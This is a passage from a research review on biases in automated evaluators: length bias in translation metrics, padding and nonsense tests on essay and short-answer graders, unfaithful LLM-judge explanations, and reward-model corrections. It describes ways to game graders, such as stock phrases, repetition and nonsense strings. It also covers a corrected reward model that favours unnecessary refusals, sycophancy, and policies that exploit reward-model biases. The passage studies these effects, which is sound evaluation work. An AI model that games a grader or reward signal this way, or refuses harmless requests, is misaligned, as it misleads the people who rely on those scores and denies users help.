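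They tested six metrics this way. MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi are learned metrics trained on human scores. The other four use AutoMQM, a method in which a language model lists the errors in a translation and their severity. It follows a human marking scheme that deducts 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one, on a 100-point scale. The second column of the table shows how much the score fell from one segment to five, as a range across languages. The last two columns come from a separate test, on a slightly different set of metrics, and show how often a metric scored the shorter of two equally good translations higher.

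| Metric | Fall in score | Shorter preferred, from English | Shorter preferred, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | – | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| AutoMQM, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.0 (fine-tuned) | 1.7–5.3 | – | – |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8–8.6 | – | – |
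| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 40.6% | 42.2% |

All six metrics gave the five-segment passages lower average scores in every language. With MetricX, the score fell for about 80% of the 472 documents. A developer who kept only translations above a fixed score would therefore discard more of the long ones, even if they were perfect.

Even a well-calibrated metric could show some of this fall. Suppose that one in four segments in which a metric detects no error actually contains a minor one. The expected loss is then 1 point per segment, so the metric should score five segments 4 points lower than one. If the test includes only passages that really are perfect, the metric will appear to have a length bias of that size. Noisy human marks can similarly make an ideal essay scorer seem to over-reward length. But a fall of 13.5 points would require about 0.84 undetectable minor errors per added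 segment, which is hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the falls are much larger than occasional flaws in the translations would produce.

MetricX's penalty on longer texts has been traced to its training data, where perfect translations become rarer as texts get longer. This pattern has been described as a skew, though ordinary machine translations would show it too. If each segment had a 60% chance of being perfect, independently of the others, only 8% of five-segment passages would be perfect. Longer passages would therefore tend to contain more errors, but adding a correct sentence does not add an error, so a metric that lowers its score for that sentence is using length as a shortcut.

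### Choosing between translations

In the growing passages, the source gets longer too, but someone choosing among several translations of the same source needs to know whether a metric prefers the shorter ones. To test this, the team used a language model to write five paraphrases of each reference translation. They selected the two that scored highest on a version of MetricX that sees the reference and is less sensitive to length, and discarded pairs whose scores were too close or too far apart. Two bilingual annotators then judged each remaining pair without being told which version was shorter. The team kept the 1,759 pairs whose two versions both annotators considered equally good.

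The learned metrics tended to favour the shorter version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer one and the two smaller language models were close to neutral. The results for the smaller models cover only about half the pairs, because the team's program often could not read their output, particularly for long texts. Pooled over all languages and both directions, MetricX preferred the shorter version in 54.2% of pairs and Gemini Flash in 41.5%. With 1,759 pairs, chance would rarely move a metric more than about 2.4 points from 50%, so MetricX's preference is probably real, but small. All the tested metrics are thus biased against length as more correct text is added, but only the learned ones are when the content stays the same.

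Larger versions of MetricX did not prefer shorter translations any less. For translations from English, the three sizes preferred the shorter one in 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% of pairs, from smallest to largest. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the training data, rather than a lack of capacity, causes the penalty. However, this comparison used the paraphrases, while their explanation concerns the growing passages.

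The one correction they tested changes what the metric learns to predict:

error density = error score / length

After training, Zhang and colleagues multiply the predicted error density by the length to recover an ordinary error score. This reduced the penalty on passages of more than three segments. On standard tests, agreement with human judgements stayed within 1.5 points of the original model, though the density-trained model did slightly better on single sentences and slightly worse on the longest texts. One measure of how well a metric ranks translation systems rose from 86.9 to 87.8 for sentences and fell from 85.9 to 84.7 for texts of up to 2,000 tokens. The drop on long texts may have occurred because length does help to predict errors in ordinary machine translations. They do not report whether the correction changed the metric's choices between paraphrases.

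### When a partial-input baseline fails

A model may be able to predict the scores in a dataset without understanding a word, even when neither the source nor the translation predicts them alone. For example, half the sources might end in a full stop and half in an exclamation mark. One translation system copies the punctuation and translates well, while another always swaps the two marks and translates badly. A model could then tell the good translations from the bad by checking whether the final marks match, but the mark in either text alone would not help.

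| Source ends with | Translation ends with | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Full stop | Good |
| Full stop | Exclamation mark | Bad |
| Exclamation mark | Full stop | Bad |
| Exclamation mark | Exclamation mark | Good |

A program that checks only whether the two marks match is right every time, but it would also approve a translation that changed "The meeting is on Tuesday." to "The meeting is on Thursday." If the four rows are equally common and nothing else in either half predicts the label, a source-only model and a translation-only model are each right 50% of the time. That is no better than guessing, so an auditor who tested only those two models might wrongly conclude that the dataset requires a comparison of meanings.

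Feng and colleagues built a dataset of this kind from SNLI, which has the same task and labels as MNLI. They added one code word to the first sentence of each pair (the premise) and one to the second (the hypothesis). Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, but each combination of two words identified a label exactly. Neither word was therefore enough alone, as with the planted cue that depended on the order of two nonsense words.

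Feng and colleagues then looked for less artificial cases in the original SNLI data. A BERT model given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 88.3% for one given both sentences. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. They consider this an artefact because the extra noun looks useless to a person. In one of their examples, the noun "camera" led the model to answer correctly that "The young boy is crying" contradicted the premise. Pictures of children near cameras tended to show them smiling.

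This evidence is weaker than the constructed example, since a single noun can sometimes give relevant information about a scene. But it does show that a model can gain from a crude combination of the two halves that a hypothesis-only baseline would miss. Filtering a dataset with such baselines has the same problem. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. Feng and colleagues note that BERT, which is much stronger and saw the full input, then solved the dataset easily.

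### When a partial-input baseline succeeds

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists but does not establish that other models use it. The length-only baseline for essays has the same limit. In quality estimation, the cues might not be a fault in the data, because fluency is part of quality.

Behnke and colleagues' test comes closer to answering the question because it hides the source from a model trained on both halves. For English–German, however, the earlier formula shows that the correlation between the model's scores with and without the source could be anywhere from −0.69 to almost 1, so an auditor should also compare the two sets of scores directly, sentence by sentence.

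Gain and colleagues more directly tested metrics that receive a source, a translation and a reference. In one test, they kept a good translation and its reference but replaced the source with an unrelated sentence. In another, they restored the source and replaced the reference. The table gives average scores over 6,902 examples.

| Metric | Correct inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
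| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 |

COMET's score hardly fell when the translation was unrelated to the source, while XCOMET-XXL's fell by almost half. A baseline trained on one half of the data could not have revealed this difference. The test is crude because an unrelated source is much easier to detect than one mistranslated word. XCOMET-XXL may use the source and still miss the smaller errors that matter in practice.

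A developer can also train a model to rely more on the source. Behnke and colleagues trained MonoTransQuest on a second task, distinguishing real sentence pairs from shuffled ones. For English–German ratings, the translation-only correlation fell from 0.42 to −0.08, while the full-input correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.42. For English–Chinese, the translation-only correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.13, with a small loss on the full input. Penalising the model for anything it could predict from the translation alone worked less well, lowering the full-input English–German correlation to 0.21, probably because it also removed useful information about fluency.

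The fall in the translation-only correlations does not prove that the retrained model judges adequacy better, because a model that has learned to reject mismatched pairs may give erratic scores when the source is missing. Better evidence comes from the Romanian–English data, where many fluent translations have the wrong meaning. Without any training on that language pair, the original English–German model reached a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, and the retrained one reached 0.56. The English–Chinese model improved only from 0.49 to 0.52.

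## Rewriting a text and scoring it again

In a paired rewriting test, the kind of experiment that Demirkiran and Ernstberger require, the auditor changes one feature of a text and compares the new score with the old one. The text stays complete, which avoids a problem with hiding the source from a translation metric. No user would submit an input without the source, so the metric's scores on it may be erratic.

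### Averaging the differences

For an evaluator g, an edit T and n texts, the main result is

average change = (1/n) Σ [g(T(xᵢ)) − g(xᵢ)]

This method compares each text with its own rewrite, so differences in quality between texts don't affect the result. The average change in score shows the size and direction of the effect, while the flip rate counts changed decisions. But gains and losses can cancel. If a scorer raised half the essays by one mark and lowered the other half by one mark, the average change would be 0.

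Researchers often convert the average into a paired Cohen's d, which expresses it in standard deviations. Two formulas go by that name:

d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

d = average change / standard deviation of the scores

The first formula measures how consistent the change is, and the second measures how large it is compared with the usual differences between texts. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and an edit lowers them by 0.1 on average, with the changes having a standard deviation of 0.05. The edit then appears to have a very large effect by the first formula (−2) and a very small one by the second (−0.1).

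### Padding answers to a judgment test

Walsh and Ivan applied the paired test to a situational judgment test, in which students read or watch a scenario and say how they would respond. In one scenario, two friends leading a group project disagree about a strict schedule. Students are asked how the friends could have planned better with the group. A good answer suggests ways to handle the disagreement.

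The scorer uses a language model to look for features of the answer, such as signs of collaboration, and a regression to turn them into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan trained it on responses that human raters had scored. They designed it to reward personal and professional skills and ignore writing style. Both work for Acuity Insights, the company behind the test and the scorer, so they had an interest in a good result.

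They selected 545 responses, spread evenly across low and high scores, and added four kinds of text. Their published d values fit the second formula.

| Text added | Average words | Average score | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the response | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| The name of the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
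| A stock phrase | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

The summary is the best evidence about length. It made responses 77% longer without repeating them or answering the question, and the average score barely changed. Copying the response lowered the score slightly.

The stock phrase promised a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental approach. Walsh and Ivan point out that this is meaningful content, so students may deserve some of the extra credit. Weak responses must have gained more than strong ones, because the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02. A straight-line fit implies that responses that originally scored 1 gained at least 0.4 points on average, while those that scored 5 gained nothing. A memorised sentence is therefore worth more to a weak student than the average effect (d = 0.16) suggests.

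### Spelling, reading level and a change of question

To test spelling, Walsh and Ivan gave each character a fixed chance of a random substitution, deletion or insertion. The effect on scores stayed very small until about 30% of characters were wrong. The average score fell to 2.80 (d = −0.25) at 35% and to 1.70 at 50%. People's spelling mistakes are more predictable than these random errors, so the scorer would probably tolerate them even better. This tolerance is a strength in a test of judgment but would be a fault in a test of written English.

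The spelling results also give a rough idea of the noise in the scores. With 10% of characters wrong, the average score rose by 0.10, although misspelling surely doesn't improve an answer. The stock phrase's gain of 0.17 is not much larger. Walsh and Ivan compared the edited responses' scores with the original scores and did not report scoring the unedited responses again, which would have measured the noise directly.

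For reading level, GPT-5 mini rewrote each response in simpler or more complex English while trying to preserve its meaning. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade needed to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

| Average grade | Average words | Average score | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 3.00 | −0.09 |
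| 6.5 | 48.9 | 3.05 | −0.05 |
| 7.6 | 48.2 | 3.10 | −0.01 |
| 8.6 | 47.7 | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 10.5 (originals) | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| 13.2 | 48.9 | 3.22 | 0.10 |

Walsh and Ivan describe the score differences as very small or negligible between sets of responses up to about six grade levels apart. One response still scored 4.6 after its reading level fell from grade 11.7 to grade 2.5. But the average scores rise almost steadily with reading level, and the gap between the lowest and highest is 0.33 points, slightly more than the points lost for copying the whole response. Some of that gap may reflect lost content, because the simplest versions were also the shortest. However, the versions at grades 4.7 and 13.2 have average lengths within two words of each other, and their average scores still differ by 0.22 points. Either the scorer gives style a little weight or the simpler versions lost some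 of their meaning.

Walsh and Ivan also paired the responses with the wrong questions, a change that should lower the score. The average score fell to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill and to 2.38 when it tested the same one. The scorer responds to content, though a general answer about collaboration seems to earn some credit on any question about collaboration.

### Earlier attacks on automated graders

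Walsh and Ivan contrast their result with an earlier study by Ravindran and Choi, who also copied each response in full. In that study, the scorer was a fine-tuned transformer (the type of network behind BERT), and its marks rose by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. That is 19% of the scale's range, whereas scores on the judgment test fell by 7% of its range. Walsh and Ivan suggest that scorers built on large language models may overcome the older systems' dependence on length.

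The two studies used different tests and different scorers, so comparing them can't show that the language model caused the difference. The regression may matter more, because it weighs features of the answer related to skills such as collaboration, and a second copy of an answer adds no new ones. A language model that marked answers directly might still give higher marks for the extra text.

Graders of short factual answers have also failed this test. In *A Transformer for SAG* (2022), Willms and Padó fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge students' answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. In one of their two collections, which came from a tutoring system for electrical circuits, correct answers had a median length of 54 characters and incorrect ones 41. On new questions from that collection, the grader accepted 10.5% of the incorrect answers. Writing each answer out twice raised that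 rate to 30.9%, and three times to 41.1%.

Willms and Padó also generated nonsense from the words in the test answers. The grader accepted 2.5% of the short nonsense answers about circuits and 57% of the long ones. Length may explain the difference, but a longer random string is also more likely to contain the words a correct answer needs. The repeated answers contain no new words, so they are better evidence of a length shortcut.

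In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) tested two graders with 25,000 fake answers, including random letters, lists of nouns and real answers with the words shuffled. A traditional classifier based on short sequences of letters and words gave zero marks to about 77% of them, while a neural network did so for only 53%.

The traditional classifier gave the string in the title full marks on a chemistry question. The string contains the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg", which probably occur in words typical of correct answers, such as "constant". Letter sequences also help a grader recognise "bambboo" as a misspelling of "bamboo". When Ding and colleagues removed letter sequences and single words from the classifier's features, it rejected nearly all nonsense of most types, but it became worse at recognising correct answers with spelling errors. Adding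 shuffled answers to the training data harmed the marking of real answers less, though the classifier still accepted some nonsense.

### Vocabulary and structure in literary prose

Rewriting tests can also compare what an evaluator responds to with the reasons it gives. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) studied DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Across 30 texts, from prize-winning novels to forum posts, its reasoning often included praise for precise vocabulary and word choice in the better writing.

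Moëll then took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and damaged one quality at a time by hand. In the vocabulary version of Morrison's *Beloved*, for instance, "spiteful" became "mean" and "venom" became "anger". The table shows the average drop in score on a ten-point scale. DeepSeek scored every version five times, while QwQ, a second reasoning model, scored each one once.

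| Damage | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Simplifying the vocabulary lowered DeepSeek's scores about a seventh as much as simplifying the structure did. The gap looks much smaller in Moëll's Cohen's d values, 0.90 for vocabulary and 1.36 for structure, because they follow the first formula and the vocabulary losses varied little. These values cannot be compared with Walsh and Ivan's figures.

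Moëll offers three explanations. Sentence structure may dominate the judgment so much that word choice adds little, or vocabulary may really be secondary for this model, as it arguably is in Hemingway's plain prose. The third is that DeepSeek recognised the passages and scored them by their reputation. In the first part of the study, it named the source of four of the five literary texts in its reasoning. Moëll considers recognition a less likely explanation because scores fell sharply when all the types of damage were combined. But the drop doesn't rule it out, because a passage with a few simpler words is much easier to recognise than one with every quality damaged.

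The edits also differed in how much they damaged the text. Replacing some words with synonyms is a smaller change than breaking up every long sentence, and the two changes have no common unit of measurement. Without human scores for the same versions, nobody can tell whether DeepSeek gives vocabulary too little weight or the synonym edits did little harm.

The averages also depend heavily on the author. Simpler structure lowered Fitzgerald's score by 6.2 points, and a generic voice lowered Woolf's by 5.7 but Orwell's by only 0.4. Moëll calculates confidence intervals as if the 25 scores for each kind of damage were independent, although they come from only five passages. For structure, an interval based on the passages would be roughly three times as wide.

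### Stated reasons and actual scores

DeepSeek's explanations include praise for vocabulary, but simpler words changed its scores only slightly. This suggests that the explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not reflect how the model arrives at a score. It isn't proof, because other features of the passages could carry the same information as the vocabulary.

Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, tested faithfulness by editing the explanations instead of the texts. Three open language models judged summaries and stories. Each model listed the errors it found, with a comment and a severity from 1 to 5 for each, then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered the list and had the model produce the score again.

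Raising every severity by one point changed between 13% and 34% of the scores, depending on the model and the collection of texts. Rewriting the comments to match the higher severities increased the range to 25–62%. Adding a fake error that marked the whole text as completely compromised still left between 29% and 81% of the scores unchanged. Removing errors from the list occasionally lowered the score.

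Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the explanations have limited faithfulness. They suggest that the models may lack clear reference points or give too little weight to their own error analysis when scoring. Some of the unchanged scores are less worrying, because a text that already has the lowest score cannot lose more, and a small change in severity may not justify a whole point. A judge that still has access to the text might also be right to ignore the fake error. The experiment therefore shows that scores do not follow mechanically from the listed errors, but it is weaker evidence that the original lists had no influence.

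One solution is to calculate the score from the errors with a fixed formula. TIGERScore does this by adding up penalties, although Terentowicz and colleagues note that it agrees less well with human judgments. The scorer for the judgment test has a similar design. Its regression shows exactly how much each feature counts, but not why the language model marked a feature as present.

### Edits that change more than one thing

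An edit meant to change one feature usually changes others too. Repeating a response in full doubles its length but also makes it repetitive. If a scorer rewarded length and penalised repetition, the two effects could cancel, and neither would appear to affect the score. Repetition can also exaggerate the apparent effect of length, as it may have done in the essay that repeated its paragraphs 37 times.

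A second edit can help separate the effects of length and repetition. The summary of the scenario added nearly as many words as the copy did, but the average score was 0.30 points higher. The drop after copying therefore probably came from repetition, unless the summary's content raised the score enough to hide a penalty for length.

Programs make edits like these exactly, but the results often look odd. Language models write more natural versions but also change things they weren't asked to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature it was supposed to alter. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes more positive and then negative again, GPT-4o produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

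Such side effects can create a false result. Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to switch its first letter from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, yet one review with typos scored −7.6 in its original form and −5.6 after the rewrite. The gain came from the corrected typos, but someone comparing only the two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

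### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

RATE, the method Reber and colleagues propose, adds a second rewrite that restores the original feature. The second rewrite of that review began with a vowel again but still had no typos, and it also scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites' scores is 0, as it should be.

For the effect of length, with R for the reward model's score, the method works as follows:

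- If the original is long, shorten it and then lengthen the result. The effect is R(lengthened again) − R(shortened).
- If the original is short, lengthen it and then shorten the result. The effect is R(lengthened) − R(shortened again).

The estimated effect is the average score difference over all the texts. The averages for long and short originals can also be reported separately, because shortening a long answer may not have the same effect as lengthening a short one.

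The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one. The second is that the effects of these changes simply add to the effect of the chosen feature. If a is the part of the score that depends on length and b is the part that depends on the unwanted changes, then for a long original

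one rewrite: a(long) − a(short) + b(original) − b(first rewrite)

two rewrites: a(long) − a(short) + b(second rewrite) − b(first rewrite)

Under the first assumption, the last two terms of the second line cancel on average, but those of the first line do not, because the original has not been rewritten.

As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words in the reviews that began with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. In another test, they estimated the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier, an effect that should be close to zero. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, RATE's estimate stayed stable and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly. Both were near zero, so the second rewrite made little practical difference in this test.

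Rewriting a text a second time can greatly change the estimated effect of length on reward model scores. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. One short, informal answer about the controls in shooting games scored 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and the version shortened again scored 0.147, so most of the increase remained after the extra length was removed. Averaged over the eight answers, the estimated effect of length is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. Eight texts are too few to settle the question, but in the full results, simple comparisons of long and short answers also gave much larger effects of length than RATE, the double-rewrite method. The researchers suggest that the length bias of reward models may be mostly an artefact of such simple comparisons.

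That conclusion may go too far. If GPT-4o changed the length of an answer by less than the usual difference between long and short answers, RATE would estimate a smaller effect for that reason alone. The first assumption is also doubtful for length, since a model that lengthens an answer has to add something. If it adds headings or examples when it lengthens and removes them when it shortens, even the double rewrite will attribute their effect to length.

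The second assumption could fail for students' essays. Suppose a scorer rewards length only in essays with many errors. Both rewrites would probably be free of errors, so RATE would find no effect of length, even though the scorer would still reward padding in students' error-filled essays. An auditor can look for such problems by comparing the scores of the original texts with those of the twice-rewritten texts. If the scores differ, as they did for the answer about shooting games, the rewriter has changed something besides length.

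## Reward models after one feature is corrected

When an audit finds that a reward model favours long answers, its developers can try to correct that preference without changing how the model scores other features. A failed correction can affect many answers, because the developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

### How a small preference for length grows

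Developers usually fit a reward model to its pairs of chosen and rejected responses with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, then

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

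In open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen 56% to 63% of the time, according to earlier work cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). If the share is 60%, a reward model whose only input is which response is longer would learn to score the longer one higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Training a language model against these scores makes that lead matter far more. The usual objective rewards high scores but charges a price, β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best possible policy under this objective:

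π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

If the starting model writes a long and a short answer to a prompt equally often, a lead of 0.41 for the long answer with β = 0.1 changes its odds from 1:1 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58:1. At this optimum, the trained model would write the long answer 98% of the time, although people preferred it 60% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the optimum but shifts the odds in the same direction.

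Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that most of the rise in reward during training came from longer responses. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the measured improvement over the starting model. Either the longer responses were better, or the tests of quality also favoured length.

### Removing a direction for length

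In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases in five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of public rankings. To test for length bias, they generated three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

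All five reward models failed. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, rewarded verbosity. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to prevent this, but those models penalised verbosity instead, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

The correction works on the vector h that the network computes just before the score. The team averaged h over the verbose answers and over the concise ones, and scaled the difference between the two averages to a length of 1. This gives a direction, p, called a probe. They then removed whatever part of each response's vector lay along it:

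corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If the score is a linear function of the vector, this correction must give the verbose and concise answers used to build the probe the same average score, because their average vectors differ only along p. Results on other texts are therefore better evidence of whether the correction works.

On RewardBench2, the correction lowered the Spearman correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067 for the DeBERTa model, but raised it from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models. The correction should raise the correlation in a model that penalises verbosity. Skywork-Llama-8B could score longer responses higher overall because they were often better, yet still mark down an answer for extra words. An auditor who expected every correlation to fall towards zero would have thought the correction had failed. The penalty on auto-markers' correlation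 with word count could lead to the same mistake.

A more practical test is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes many answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 answers per prompt, the probe reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Probes also reduced two other biases. The five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. A probe for hedging reduced this bias in all five. All five also favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and a probe significantly reduced this bias in three.

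Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, resisted correction. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to questions that reward models could otherwise answer, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The reward models also favoured or penalised the styles of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but some individual correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4. Fein and colleagues class this bias as resistant too, because style is mixed up with content and has many sources.

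Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length probe. The loss is small, but the formal test was lenient because it was designed only to rule out a loss of five points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's public ranking.

### A correction that reverses the bias

RM-Bench measures style bias more directly. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. A language model rewrote the responses so that each exists in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The benchmark pairs every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one and groups the nine pairings into three splits.

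| Correct response | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: long, plain | Incorrect: long, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Long, plain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Long, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A preference for long, formatted text helps a reward model on the Easy split, where the correct response has the richer style, and hurts it on the Hard split. Reward models typically do much better on Easy than on Hard, and researchers often report a gain on Hard as evidence that they have reduced the bias.

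A program that always picked the shorter response would do extremely well on Hard. It would correctly judge nearly all pairs of a short correct response and a long incorrect one, and probably most pairs of the third kind, because Markdown adds characters. It would fail on Easy for the same reason and score around 50% on Normal. A high Hard score can therefore come from ignoring style or from a bias towards brevity.

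Wang and colleagues produced a real example as a baseline for their own method. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, on about 74,500 preference pairs. They then trained it again with a weight on each pair that depended only on length. Let ζ be the chosen response's lead in words, standardised across all pairs. From the figures they report, the weight works out at about

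weight = 0.97 − 2.47ζ

for ζ between −1 and 1, and 1 for all other pairs. Under their method, a negative weight means that the chosen and rejected responses swap places in training.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 45.6 | 74.0 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | −25.7 | 64.6 |
| Patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 19.7 | 72.5 |

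The length-only weights raised Hard accuracy by 30 points, more than twice the gain from patterning, the researchers' own method. But Easy accuracy fell by 41 points, leaving it below Hard accuracy. The new model was biased towards plainer, shorter responses. Measured by the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, this bias was a little over half as large as the old one. Accuracy on RewardBench2 also fell by more than nine points.

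The formula makes this less surprising, because training on its weights teaches a preference for brevity. The weight is negative above ζ = 0.39, so in many pairs where people had chosen the longer response, the model was trained to prefer the shorter one. At ζ = 1, a pair counted one and a half times, with the preference swapped. At ζ = −1, where the chosen response was usually the shorter one, a pair counted 3.4 times.

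Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the size of these weights to their own method instead of tuning them, and they ran the baseline only once. A gentler correction for length might have worked much better. The result still shows a clear problem with the benchmark, because the Hard score alone would have ranked the worst of the three models first.

### An average gap can hide opposite biases

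Patterning estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's error on each RM-Bench split. It then calculates weights that should raise the error on Easy and lower it on Hard, and retrains the model with them. Because the method targets RM-Bench directly, better scores there partly reflect that targeting. RewardBench2 is a more independent check, though Wang and colleagues also consulted it when choosing their settings.

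Over five runs, patterning raised Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6%, so the average gap between the splits fell from 45.2 to 17.0 points. The gaps vary widely between kinds of prompt. The last column shows a second version, which set a separate target for each kind.

| Prompts | Easy minus Hard, before | Patterning | Patterning by kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
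| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 | 46.5 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 42.1 | 27.4 |
| Harmful requests | 2.2 | −7.0 | 0.6 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 21.4 | −36.9 | 9.9 |

The first version removed the bias in chat, left it unchanged in code, and reversed it for harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these requests is to answer rather than refuse. When the answer was long and the refusal short, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

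Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them. Resetting their weights to 1 and training again brought accuracy on those Easy pairs back to 83.0% without lowering overall accuracy on Hard. In these training pairs, people had good reason to prefer the longer response, because it was a helpful answer instead of an unnecessary refusal.

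The second version avoided the reversal. Its average gap was wider, at 29.4 points, partly because it had no large negative gap to offset the positive ones. It also lost more accuracy on RewardBench2, 4.3 points against 1.4. Neither version is clearly better. The first looks better on the average gap alone, but it chose a short refusal over a long, helpful answer almost half the time.

### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

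A benchmark such as RM-Bench tests a reward model on fixed texts. Lamparth and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the probe study, argue that such tests can miss what happens when a language model trains against the corrected scores. If length no longer raises the score, the language model may exploit other features that do, such as confident wording or agreement with the user. They call this reward bias substitution.

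The formula for the best policy shows how it could happen. Suppose a language model's answers vary in length and in expressed confidence, each with a standard deviation of 1. The two have a correlation of −0.5, because hedging takes extra words. The reward model adds 0.2 for each standard deviation of either feature, and β is 0.1. If the features are normally distributed, training changes the average of each by

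(its own reward + correlation × the other feature's reward) / β

Before any correction, the change in both length and confidence is (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.1 = 1, so answers become one standard deviation longer and one standard deviation more confident. When the reward for length is removed, the change in length becomes (0 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.1 = −1, and the change in confidence becomes 0.2/0.1 = 2. Confidence rises twice as much as before, although its reward is unchanged.

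If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the starting model, confidence would rise by 2 with or without the correction. The same correction to the same reward model can therefore shift the bias with one starting model and not with another. An auditor who examined only the reward model's scores on a fixed set of texts could not tell which would happen. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every text.

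They also tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score, with four runs at each level.

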